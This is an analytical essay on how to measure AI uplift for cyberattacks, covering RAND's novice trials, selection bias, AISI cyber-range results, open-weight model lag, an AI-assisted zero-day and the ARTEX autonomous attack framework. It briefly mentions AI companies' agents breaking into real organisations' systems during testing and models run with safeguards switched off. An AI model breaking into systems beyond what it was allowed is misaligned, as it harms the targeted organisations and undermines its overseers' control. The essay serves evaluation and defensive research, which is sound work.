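RAND's harder chains were so difficult that nearly everyone got the lowest score, which is called a floor effect. Even so, the chatbots of 2025 almost certainly didn't enable a large share of participants to finish a chain. If nobody without AI had finished, just six finishers among the 78 people with AI would have been a significant difference (p = 0.03).

But AI could have multiplied a very low success rate without the trial detecting it. If one person in 78 finished without AI and four in 78 finished with it, the rate would have quadrupled, yet the difference would be far from statistically significant (p = 0.37). A fourfold increase could matter a lot if thousands of people are trying. A floor effect also hides partial progress, because someone who would get stuck at the second step without AI and at the ninth with it counts as a failure either way.

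Researchers can avoid this by piloting the tasks and choosing some that a fair number of people manage without AI. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing on bottleneck tasks, the steps where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. To test a late step, researchers should start every participant at the point where the earlier steps have succeeded. If only people who completed the earlier steps attempt it, the groups may no longer be comparable, because AI may have changed who got that far.

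### Why "2.2 times faster" can mislead

The same selection problem affects RAND's finding that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, because the comparison leaves out everyone who didn't finish. The result also wasn't statistically significant. A larger trial could estimate the difference more precisely, but it wouldn't remove the selection problem.

Two hypothetical trials show how badly this can go wrong. Each has 100 people per group and a limit of eight hours.

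| | AI helps | AI hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Finishers without AI | 10 experts in 3 hours each | 10 experts in 2 hours each, 10 beginners in 6 |
| Finishers with AI | 10 experts in 2 hours each, 20 beginners in 6 | 10 experts in 2 hours each |
| Average time of finishers, without and with AI | 3.0 and 4.7 hours | 4.0 and 2.0 hours |
| Average time of everyone, counting non-finishers as 8 hours | 7.5 and 7.0 hours | 7.2 and 7.4 hours |

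In the first trial, AI speeds up the experts and lets 20 beginners finish who wouldn't have without it, but the people who finish with AI look slower than those who finish without it. The finishers with AI look twice as fast in the second trial, even though AI speeds up nobody and causes ten people to fail.

The last row avoids the error by keeping everyone in the comparison. Hong and colleagues used such a method and found that people with AI completed one laboratory task, growing cells, about six days sooner. RAND's figure of 2.2 could be too high or too low. If AI mainly enabled slower people to finish, as the 18-point gain may indicate, the figure probably understates how much AI speeds up a given novice.

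### Novices, experts and stand-ins for criminals

Trials with novices test whether AI creates new attackers, which is close to what the UK AI Security Institute wanted to know when it commissioned RAND to study people below expert level. They can't show what AI does for an experienced ransomware group, which may do far more damage per attack. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and if they are working on something new, it is harder to define success. (METR is discussing biology, but a trial of experts looking for unknown software flaws would face the same difficulties.)

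Researchers also need to define "novice." Someone who has never opened a command line and a computer science student who has never hacked anything could both qualify, and AI might help one much more than the other.

Neither kind of trial can recruit actual criminals. Several researchers told Paskov and colleagues that they have to use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ. A volunteer who makes no progress may stop after an hour, while a criminal who expects a ransom may keep going for weeks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives can dramatically affect performance. Paying for success would make volunteers try harder, but it would also give the comparison group a reason to cheat by using AI.

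### Safeguards on or off

Half of the people with AI in the RAND trial encountered refusals, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards. That is the right way to estimate what a typical member of the public could do with those products. It is less informative about an attacker who knows how to get around the refusals or uses an open model without them.

Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) switched off. Developers should do the same when testing whether a model needs safeguards, because a capable model with good safeguards looks the same as an incapable one. Testing whether the safeguards are good enough requires leaving them on.

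Refusals can also turn a detectable effect into a null result. Suppose a model that never refuses raises completion from 20% to 50%, but refusals eliminate the gain for half of the users. The trial will then measure a gain of about 15 points, and its statistical power will drop from nearly 100% to 57%.

Researchers could separate the effect of the model's ability from that of its safeguards by comparing three groups: one without AI, one using AI with safeguards, and one using AI without them. But splitting 157 people three ways leaves about 52 in each group, which raises the smallest gain the trial could reliably detect from 20 points to 25.

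The provider may also change the safeguards during a trial that lasts several months. Paskov and colleagues point out that the comparison between groups can remain fair if the change affects all the AI users equally. But the trial then measures the effect of a changing product rather than of a single version. They suggest that providers guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

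### Learning to use the model

One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects little uplift among people who have never used generative AI, but more among the same people after six months of learning. Attackers can spend six months learning, unlike volunteers who have only eight hours.

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) observed a similar problem at a 24-hour university contest. They gave 41 of the 95 contestants an AI assistant and a two-minute video on how to use it. Poor prompts and missing context often held people back more than limits in the model's reasoning did. AI agents that wrote their own prompts outscored most of the human teams on the same challenges, and the best agent would have come second. Some people with little hacking knowledge but a lot of experience with AI got competitive scores.

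The study had no comparison group without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift. The participants also rated their own AI experience, and few were at each level. Still, the study suggests that a short trial with untrained users will underestimate what a patient attacker could get from the same model. METR gives the same warning about the biology trial, in which 40% of the AI users never uploaded an image, although photos might have helped the models work out what was going wrong.

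Some evidence suggests otherwise. Everyone in the biology trial had four hours of training with AI before random assignment, and Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more AI experience benefited more. But they could test this on only one task, and a subgroup test has even less statistical power than the main comparison.

Training everyone before assigning them to groups, including those who won't get AI, keeps the groups from differing in training. Researchers can also sort people by AI experience and randomise within each level, so that both groups get the same mix. However, too much coaching would make the results apply to a kind of user who hardly exists outside the trial.

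### Counting completed steps

Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, studied 38 novices who made 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks. The researchers counted how many steps of each task a person completed. Participants with AI-generated code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). This small study found a statistically significant effect, while RAND's, with four times as many people, mostly didn't. The two studies used different tasks, but counting steps probably helped reveal the effect, since it records partial progress that a pass-or-fail score misses.

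However, the result was no longer significant when Che and colleagues calculated the effect for each task and then combined the eight estimates. The combined estimate was a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with AI-generated code would get further than a randomly chosen person without it, with an interval from 46% to 72%. A 50% chance would mean no difference. They attribute the lack of significance to the small number of tasks, which is plausible.

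They also report that weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best performers when they had the code. Part of that may be regression to the mean. If the researchers identified the weaker performers by their scores without AI, some of them had just had a bad day and would have scored better the next time with or without help.

Partial progress is also worth less to an attacker than to a researcher, because an attacker who completes nine steps out of ten hasn't stolen anything. In the biology trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, yet slightly fewer of its members completed the main sequence. Their progress might have turned into success with more time, or they might all have got stuck at the same point.

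Measuring more outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. Three chains, two skill tiers and two outcomes (completion and speed) give 12 comparisons. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The usual remedy is to name one main outcome before the trial starts. For hacking, completing the chain is a sensible main outcome, and the number of steps completed can be a secondary outcome that helps explain a null result.

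### Targets without defenders

In a CTF exercise, there is normally nobody to read the alerts, reset the stolen password or disconnect the machine. A participant whose script would have been caught by a real company's security software gets the same score as one who would have gone undetected. This is a serious gap if we want to know how much detection reduces uplift.

Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluations should now include active defenders. Including them could raise or lower the measured uplift. Defenders will notice participants sooner if AI leads those participants to try lots of commands they don't understand, but may notice too late if AI lets them finish in half the time. Defenders can also use AI, and an exercise without them leaves out that benefit.

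The drawback, besides the cost, is that the result depends on how good the defenders are. A good team might stop everybody, which would produce another floor effect. A cheaper option is to install EDR software on the targets in detection-only mode and record the alerts each participant sets off. The researchers could then count how many people in each group finished before the first serious alert, or within an hour of it. Participants would still face no real resistance, but the trial would at least measure success and detection in the same people.

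### Keeping the groups comparable

Random assignment only helps if the comparison group works without the AI under study. Search engines now show AI-generated answers, and participants can open a chatbot at home. If a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group, a true uplift of 18 points will be measured as about 14.

Hong and colleagues supplied laptops and blocked AI services on both the devices and the network. Four of the 76 people in their internet group still admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also suggest ending with an amnesty, so that participants can confess without losing their payment or facing another penalty. Participants may not confess to everything, but an amnesty is better than relying on surveillance alone.

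Denying the comparison group all AI may set the baseline too low, because real attackers who can't use the newest model can still use an older one. A trial of how much harm a new release will add should probably let the comparison group use whatever AI was already available. Such a trial would need many participants, because the difference between two models is likely to be smaller than the difference between a model and no AI.

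Researchers also have to decide how to treat people who drop out. In the biology trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. When these people were counted as failures, AI's effect on the cell-growing task was not statistically significant (p = 0.059), but it was significant among those who kept attending (p = 0.025). The first analysis is safer because people may leave for reasons connected with their group, such as frustration at not getting AI.

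That frustration is hard to prevent. In a drug trial, a placebo keeps patients from knowing which treatment they got, but people know whether they are using a chatbot. Those without one may give up earlier, and those with one may try harder. These differences in effort could account for part of RAND's onboarding uplift. If AI emboldens attackers in the same way outside the trial, the effect would still count as uplift, but it would depend on what people believe about AI as well as on what AI can do.

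### The Hack The Box competition

A much larger comparison seems to show much larger gains. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, analysed 1,078 teams in NeuroGrid, its three-day competition with 36 challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 consisted only of humans. Across all active participants, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams.

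But the article doesn't mention any random assignment, and teams seem to have chosen for themselves whether to use AI. Suppose AI does nothing, strong teams solve 40% of the challenges and weak teams solve 5%. If half of the AI teams are strong but only a tenth of the human teams are, the averages are

$$0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 22.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 5\% = 8.5\%$$

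The AI teams appear to do 2.6 times as well only because better teams chose to use AI. Adding ten thousand teams wouldn't remove this bias, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

Such a difference is plausible because NeuroGrid, which Tang and colleagues describe as a competition organised around AI agents, may have attracted people who specialise in building them. The human-only teams may have included many that signed up out of curiosity and solved a problem or two. Among the top 5% of teams, which are presumably all serious, the AI teams' solve rate was 1.7 times that of the human-only teams (27% against 16%), compared with 3.2 times among all teams. Hack The Box concludes that AI helps the best teams less, but the gap could equally have shrunk because comparing similar teams removes some of the bias. If the company took the top 5% of each group, the comparison also includes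 only six AI teams.

The results by skill level have the same weakness. Hack The Box found that low-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops, while elite teams with AI were 312% faster. In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants. These findings may not conflict, because NeuroGrid teams had to supervise agents, while RAND's participants asked a chatbot for advice. But Hack The Box ranked teams by their performance in the competition, which AI may have changed. If AI moved a weak team up to the middle of the rankings, that team no longer counted as weak, so the low-ranked group would disproportionately contain teams that AI failed to help.

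The competition has advantages over RAND's trial. It covers far more people, the participants chose to compete, and the AI could act on its own. Hack The Box could keep those advantages and fix the bias by offering a free AI agent to a random half of the teams that register without one. Some teams would decline, but comparing the whole half that received the offer with the half that didn't would still be fair.

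A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues sees a similar opportunity when companies release a new AI tool in stages. If early access depends on geography or limited computing capacity, researchers can compare the early users with those still waiting. If the company picks its most skilled customers first, the comparison will have the same flaw as NeuroGrid.

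## Judging how long a finding of failure stays valid

A study that finds AI didn't help people hack describes the models and people it tested, at the time it tested them. The finding remains true for them, but a forecast such as "AI won't help novices break into companies next year" needs separate evidence about how fast models are improving, which models attackers will be able to use, and how much of what works in a test also works against a real target.

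A finding about what AI cannot do becomes a forecast when it is repeated later without its date. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. This was a fair description of the systems available to the report's writers. In April, a model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anyone who repeated the February conclusion in May as a general fact about AI was making a forecast that the April result had already made doubtful.

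### RAND's retest

RAND's own human trial found generally insignificant gains from AI on whole attack chains, but that finding became outdated just as quickly. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total model fees. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

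The human trial ended in January 2026. Opus 4.6, a model that could overturn the trial's result, came out about a month later, in February.

The retest used a newer model, but it also replaced the chatbots with an agent. If the switch to an agent explains most of the improvement, then the models of August 2025 might have solved the challenges too, and the human trial understated what AI could do at the time. Running an agent on the older models would help settle this.

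No novices took part in the retest, so it doesn't measure uplift directly. The human trial, in which almost nobody finished the harder chains, provides a rough baseline. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but the retest was run by researchers who knew that every challenge had a solution, and a real novice might give up on a stalled run. A small trial could check this, because the expected effect is so large. If 5% of novices succeed without AI and 80% with an agent, a trial with ten people in each group would detect the difference about 90% of the time.

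Sperisen and colleagues saw a model use progress that a different model had already made on the same system. They reasonably treat this as a warning that agents can build on old break-ins that nobody has fully cleaned up. It also means that at least one run had a head start, which makes the times and costs harder to interpret. Future retests should reset the target before every run.

The retest's most important limitation is that the target systems were passive, as CTF targets usually are. The retest overturned the claim that novices can't finish these exercises, but it didn't measure how a novice with an agent would do against a company that monitors its security alerts.

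### Dating a finding by its model

The publication date of a malware report can make the AI in it look much newer than it is. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its report on the five malware families in November 2025. But PROMPTFLUX called Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast Google model from May 2024, and PROMPTSTEAL called Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from November 2024. Google identified both programs in June 2025, when it already offered the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any weakness in the answers those programs received is evidence about modest 2024 models, not about the best AI of late 2025.

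PROMPTFLUX requested "gemini-1.5-flash-latest". The suffix "latest" makes Google's service use the newest stable release, so the same file could get different answers in different months. Because malware that queries a model can improve or stop working without anyone editing it, an analyst who runs such a sample should record the date of the run and the model that answered, as well as the file's hash.

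Attackers don't necessarily want the most capable model. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report, calls Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, another small model. Findings about small models may therefore apply to actual malware for longer than the pace of progress in the most capable models suggests. But small models improve too, and an attacker who needs a better one can switch by changing a line of code.

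The model used to write a piece of AI-written malware is usually unknown. Marcus Hutchins, a malware researcher at the security company Expel, told Scholes that he had identified the exact model behind one state-backed group's code, partly from its heavy use of emojis, but few samples contain such clear clues. Without them, analysts have to use the date the sample was first seen, which is only the latest date the model could have written the code.

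### How fast models improve at hacking

We need to know how fast models are improving to say how quickly a finding of failure goes out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates this rate using time horizons. AISI collected hacking tasks and estimated how long each would take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes.

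In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, a figure the UK government repeated in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

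Other groups get similar results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research compared models' performance with the completion times of ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, a broader category that overlaps with hacking.

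If capability doubles every $D$ months, then after $t$ months it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{\,t/D}$$

Suppose somebody cites a study nine and a half months after it started, which is about the time between the start of RAND's human trial and the publication of its retest. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that models can complete has grown by 2^(9.5/4.7), or about fourfold, since the study started.

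| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 9.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 3.2 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 4.1 times |
| METR's software tasks | 4.2 months | 4.8 times |

These estimates agree fairly well, though they aren't fully independent because they use much the same method on many of the same models. Leaving out any single model changes AISI's estimate of 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0. The evidence from long tasks is weaker. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models solve almost all of them, so the test can hardly measure those models' abilities any more. AISI also relied on experts' guesses of how long most tasks take, rather than timing people doing them. It describes its curve as "not a future prediction".

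A fourfold gain in task length doesn't mean four times as many successful attacks. Going from 16 minutes to 65 changes everything for an attacker stuck on a step that takes an expert 45 minutes, and nothing for one stuck on a step that takes a week. What matters is how far the model was from succeeding. If its horizon is $H$ and the task takes an expert $L$, the trend reaches the task after

$$t = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{L}{H}\right)$$

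From a horizon of 16 minutes and at a doubling time of 4.7 months, a 45-minute task is about seven months away.

The formula can also be badly wrong. AISI estimates that its 32-step simulated attack, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Starting from Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the formula predicts that models will manage a task of that length in February 2028, but Mythos Preview did so in April 2026.

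The predicted date was too late for several reasons. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the leading model at hacking when it came out, and Mythos Preview beat the trend. Completing the attack once is also easier than succeeding 80% of the time. Finally, AISI's horizons are based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while the limit for the simulated attack is 100 million. The formula is therefore useful for choosing the latest acceptable date for a retest, but the finding may not hold until then.

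### Simulated networks

UK AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network built for practising attacks), and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in computing power produced roughly the same amount of extra progress, with no sign of levelling off. A report that a model failed should therefore state how much computing power the model used, since the same model might get further with more.

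A finding of failure should also give the exact version of the model tested. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview didn't solve the industrial range, Cooling Tower. A later checkpoint (a saved version of the same model with more training) solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The finding that Mythos Preview couldn't solve Cooling Tower therefore went out of date without the release of a new model.

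Results on narrower tests changed as quickly. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level CTF tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December 2026 that two already had. The table takes run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

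| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

AISI's forecast of failure didn't hold until the end of the year, even though AISI had better access to the models and the test than almost anyone else. Forecasts by outsiders deserve even less confidence.

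The result doesn't show that these models can break into any well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automated endpoint protection but no people to respond to its alerts, and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router gave the models direct access to internal systems from the start. All 23 successful runs were on the same network, so they don't show how well the models would do on others.

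The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable claim about the models, because better software around them, a larger budget or a human helper could improve the results. But they could succeed less often against real organisations than in the test, because defenders might stop them.

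Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes much the same distinction. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he points out that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and Help Net Security reports that he thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI didn't measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

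### When open models catch up

A finding of failure may hold only because the model's provider refuses requests and bans accounts. Open-weight models remove that protection, since anyone can download them, run them privately and strip out their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore measured how long open models take to match closed ones. In July 2026 the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

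GLM-5.2, the best open model that AISI tested, came out in June 2026. It did about as well as Opus 4.6, released that February, on short hacking tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on the longer ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months after Opus 4.5, matched it on the short tasks but did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, one of the ranges. Open models are therefore further behind at long attacks, although AISI considers its ranges weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

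This matters for RAND's retest because Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges, which resemble AISI's short tasks. By the month RAND published, a model that anyone could download could probably solve many of RAND's challenges without a provider monitoring its use. It would also have cost less. AISI puts a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

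In December 2026, Haigh gave a newer estimate of the lag, four to six months, and expects open models with hacking abilities like Astra's during 2027. That forecast assumes the lag will hold for the latest jump in abilities. AISI had warned in July that its results didn't predict whether open models would reproduce the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, let alone those of later models.

### The zero-day of May 2026

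Tests on simulated networks can't show whether criminals are making the same progress. In November 2025, Google described PROMPTFLUX as unable to compromise a victim's device. Six months later, on 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google believed the criminals had developed it with AI, and it was the first such case the company had identified. The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a popular open-source system administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it against many victims at once.

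Google has "high confidence" that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit. It cites the script's long explanatory comments, its textbook formatting and a severity score that the model apparently made up. These are the usual signs of AI-written code, but this script exploits a real, previously unknown flaw.

Those signs are better evidence that AI wrote the script than that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google's other argument is that the flaw was a logic error, in which the developer had written an exception that contradicted the login check. Language models are good at noticing such errors, while conventional scanning tools tend to miss them because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of input. This makes discovery by AI more plausible but doesn't prove it. Google doesn't think the criminals used Gemini,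 so it has no logs that could settle the question.

The attack was also less powerful than "zero-day" may suggest, because it only worked for someone who already had a valid username and password. Google thinks its own discovery may have prevented the criminals from using it. They were prominent criminals rather than beginners, and nobody knows whether they would have found another way in without AI.

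The two reports don't measure a trend, because they describe different people doing different things, and Google chose both cases because they were new. But the May case means that, since 11 May, sceptics can no longer say Google has never seen attackers get a previously unknown exploit from AI.

### What the sceptics get right

Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, is a well-qualified sceptic. Scholes interviewed him and his colleague Aaron Walton on 14 April 2026 and sums up their view as "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling", meaning that AI lets more people do more things cheaply but gives nobody fundamentally new powers.

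Some of this rests on Hutchins's own experiments. When he acted as a complete beginner, the models tended to give him malware that didn't work. When he acted as someone with moderate skill, they mostly gave him the most common techniques, which security software is best at detecting. As an expert, he worked a little faster but got no technique he couldn't have found himself.

Hutchins was an expert pretending to be a beginner, which is a weak substitute for a trial because he couldn't forget what he knew. Still, his result for beginners agrees with RAND's human trial of chatbots. RAND's retest with agents points the other way. Both results can be true, since Hutchins was asking for malware and RAND's agents were solving exercises with known weaknesses. But an agent that can run its code, read the error and fix it removes one common reason beginners' programs don't work. His finding about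 beginners needs repeating with an agent before anyone applies it to attackers in 2027.

Hutchins also doubted that fully autonomous attacks were close. He said that language models can't truly reason, and that somebody would have to build the surrounding system and make it available. He was right that such a system was missing, but in July 2026 a developer released one. ARTEX is an open-source program that turns a goal in plain language into work for several AI agents. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that a variety of attackers have used it since at least August, and that it lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations. In one campaign, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The developer took the program down in October, but copies remain available.

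Hutchins's forecast depended on nobody releasing a tool like ARTEX, and it went out of date about three months after he spoke. ARTEX still isn't fully autonomous, because people choose the targets and start the agents, and the FBI doesn't give a baseline or count the attacks that failed. Whether the models truly reason makes little difference to a network's owner. AISI watched the Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools.

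The case for detectability has held up better. Hutchins argues that behavioural detection long ago made the appearance of code unimportant, and that criminals can already buy tools that rewrite malware. The FBI's account supports him in part. ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may trigger alerts, and endpoint protection blocked some of its attempts to move through a network. However, detection can offer less protection as attacks get faster, even if the malware stays easy to detect. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, so a security team that takes four hours to act on an alert would be too late to prevent that access.

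Hutchins also says volume was never the attackers' problem, since criminals controlled millions of infected machines before AI. That is right for simple infections that spread automatically. But working through one company's network took skilled people, and the FBI says ARTEX lets small groups do this to several organisations at once, on a scale they couldn't manage before.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, against 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A sceptic can still cite that failure, as long as they give its date, but the large gains on easier challenges make it risky to predict that later models will fail too.

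Saturated tests, on which models score close to 100%, make extrapolation harder for both sides. Sperisen and colleagues think that CTF exercises are approaching this point. As sceptics say, a perfect score on an easy test is weak evidence about real attacks. It also hides further progress, because a much more capable model would get the same score.

The best remaining argument against extrapolating is that laboratory conditions differ from real operations. AISI says that an attacker would still have to get past safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access, and evade defenders or act faster than them. Improvement on a cyber range doesn't show that any of these has become easier. During testing in 2026, AI companies' own agents broke into real organisations' systems. This is evidence that agents can do so outside simulations, but not that they make human attackers more capable. ARTEX is closer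 to the evidence we need because real attackers chose to use it on real targets.

Extrapolation still has the better recent record. The eight-month doubling time, the February statement about long attacks and the prediction for Zero Energy all underestimated either what AI could do or how fast it was improving. Three underestimates don't guarantee a fourth, and AISI's remark that it sees no evidence of a slowdown is weaker than evidence that progress won't slow. But after three such errors, anyone who relies on an old finding of failure should have to explain why it still holds.

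### Setting a retest date

A simple rule is to retest one doubling time, currently about five months, after the release of the newest model in the study. If the study shows how close the model came to succeeding, the formula above may give an earlier date. If no one has retested after two doubling times, or about nine and a half months, people should cite the finding only in the past tense.

By this rule, RAND's human trial, which used chatbots from August 2025, was due for a retest around the start of 2026, while volunteers were still taking part. Human trials are too slow to repeat that often, but researchers can run the newest agents on the original challenges for a few dollars. If the agents solve what people with AI couldn't, the old finding no longer supports claims about the present, and a new human trial becomes urgent. If the agents fail, the finding stays valid somewhat longer,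 but not for another full period, because a person working with the agent might have succeeded.

The NCSC uses a blunter rule. In December 2026 it advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The rule is easy to follow, and every analysis it covered was already more than two doubling times old.

Some events should reopen a finding before its retest date.

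| Event | What to reopen | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model solves a test that all earlier models failed | Failures on tasks of similar difficulty | Zero Energy |
| A developer can't rule out a higher danger level | Failures against well-defended targets | GPT-6 Astra |
| An open model matches a closed one | Findings that depend on refusals or bans | GLM-5.2 |
| Somebody releases a tool that does the skilled work | Findings about novices | ARTEX |
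| Attackers do something with AI for the first time | Claims that AI only speeds up familiar work | The zero-day exploit |

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this threshold. That statement is the right trigger for a retest, because a retest is most useful before the capability is confirmed.

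For open models, the retest should come before release if possible, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, did this with Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) came out on 23 July, about a week before the developer planned to release the weights.

Findings of success need retest dates too, because defenders fix weaknesses. The Astra models attacked software that lacked security updates released from September 2026 onwards, and AISI plans to correct the network fault that gave the models a head start. The next version of Zero Energy will test the models from outside the network as well as inside, and they may do worse.

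## Combining the measurements into an estimate of harm

Even an up-to-date study usually measures only one part of an attack. If a trial shows that AI helps people break in, and a detection test shows that security software catches more of their malware, we still don't know whether victims will lose more money or less. A quantitative risk model gives each part of the attack a number and multiplies the numbers to get the expected harm. Murray and colleagues published nine of these models in December 2025, among the first for AI-assisted hacking.

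### Scenarios and factors

Each risk model covers one kind of attacker, target and method. The nine scenarios range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a state's best hackers stealing missile designs. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and included only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The scenarios are therefore not a fair sample of cybercrime, so uplift in most of them wouldn't mean AI helps with most attacks.

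Every scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. For ransomware attacks on small and medium companies, the estimate without AI is

$$10 \text{ groups} \times 200 \text{ attempts} \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{m} \approx \$102\text{m a year}$$

The 0.064 is itself a product of nine steps, including 60% for first access and 50% for getting malicious code to run.

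These inputs are rough. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by its developers. They narrow these to ten groups by guessing how many are teams of about ten people, attack companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through software flaws. They think the true number could be anywhere from 1 to 40. The 200 attempts are a compromise between three calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400. The two higher figures come from dividing a number of successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%, so an error in that rate would also distort the number of attempts.

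As a check, the researchers scaled up the ransom payments in this scenario to all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, compared with a reported global total of $813 million for 2024. The baseline is probably about the right size overall, but the separate factors could still be wrong if their errors cancel out.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The next step is to estimate how AI changes each factor. Nobody has measured most of these changes, so Murray and colleagues infer them from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench consists of CTF exercises, and BountyBench of flaws in real software that people reported for a reward.

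An estimator looks at one benchmark task and imagines that attackers have an AI that can solve it and every easier task. The estimator then judges, for example, how often those attackers would get their code to run. Each answer includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the estimator is that the true value lies between those two.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to do this for the ransomware scenario above, and nine took part. Each expert made 50 estimates, discussed them with the others in an online workshop and then revised them, a procedure called a modified Delphi study.

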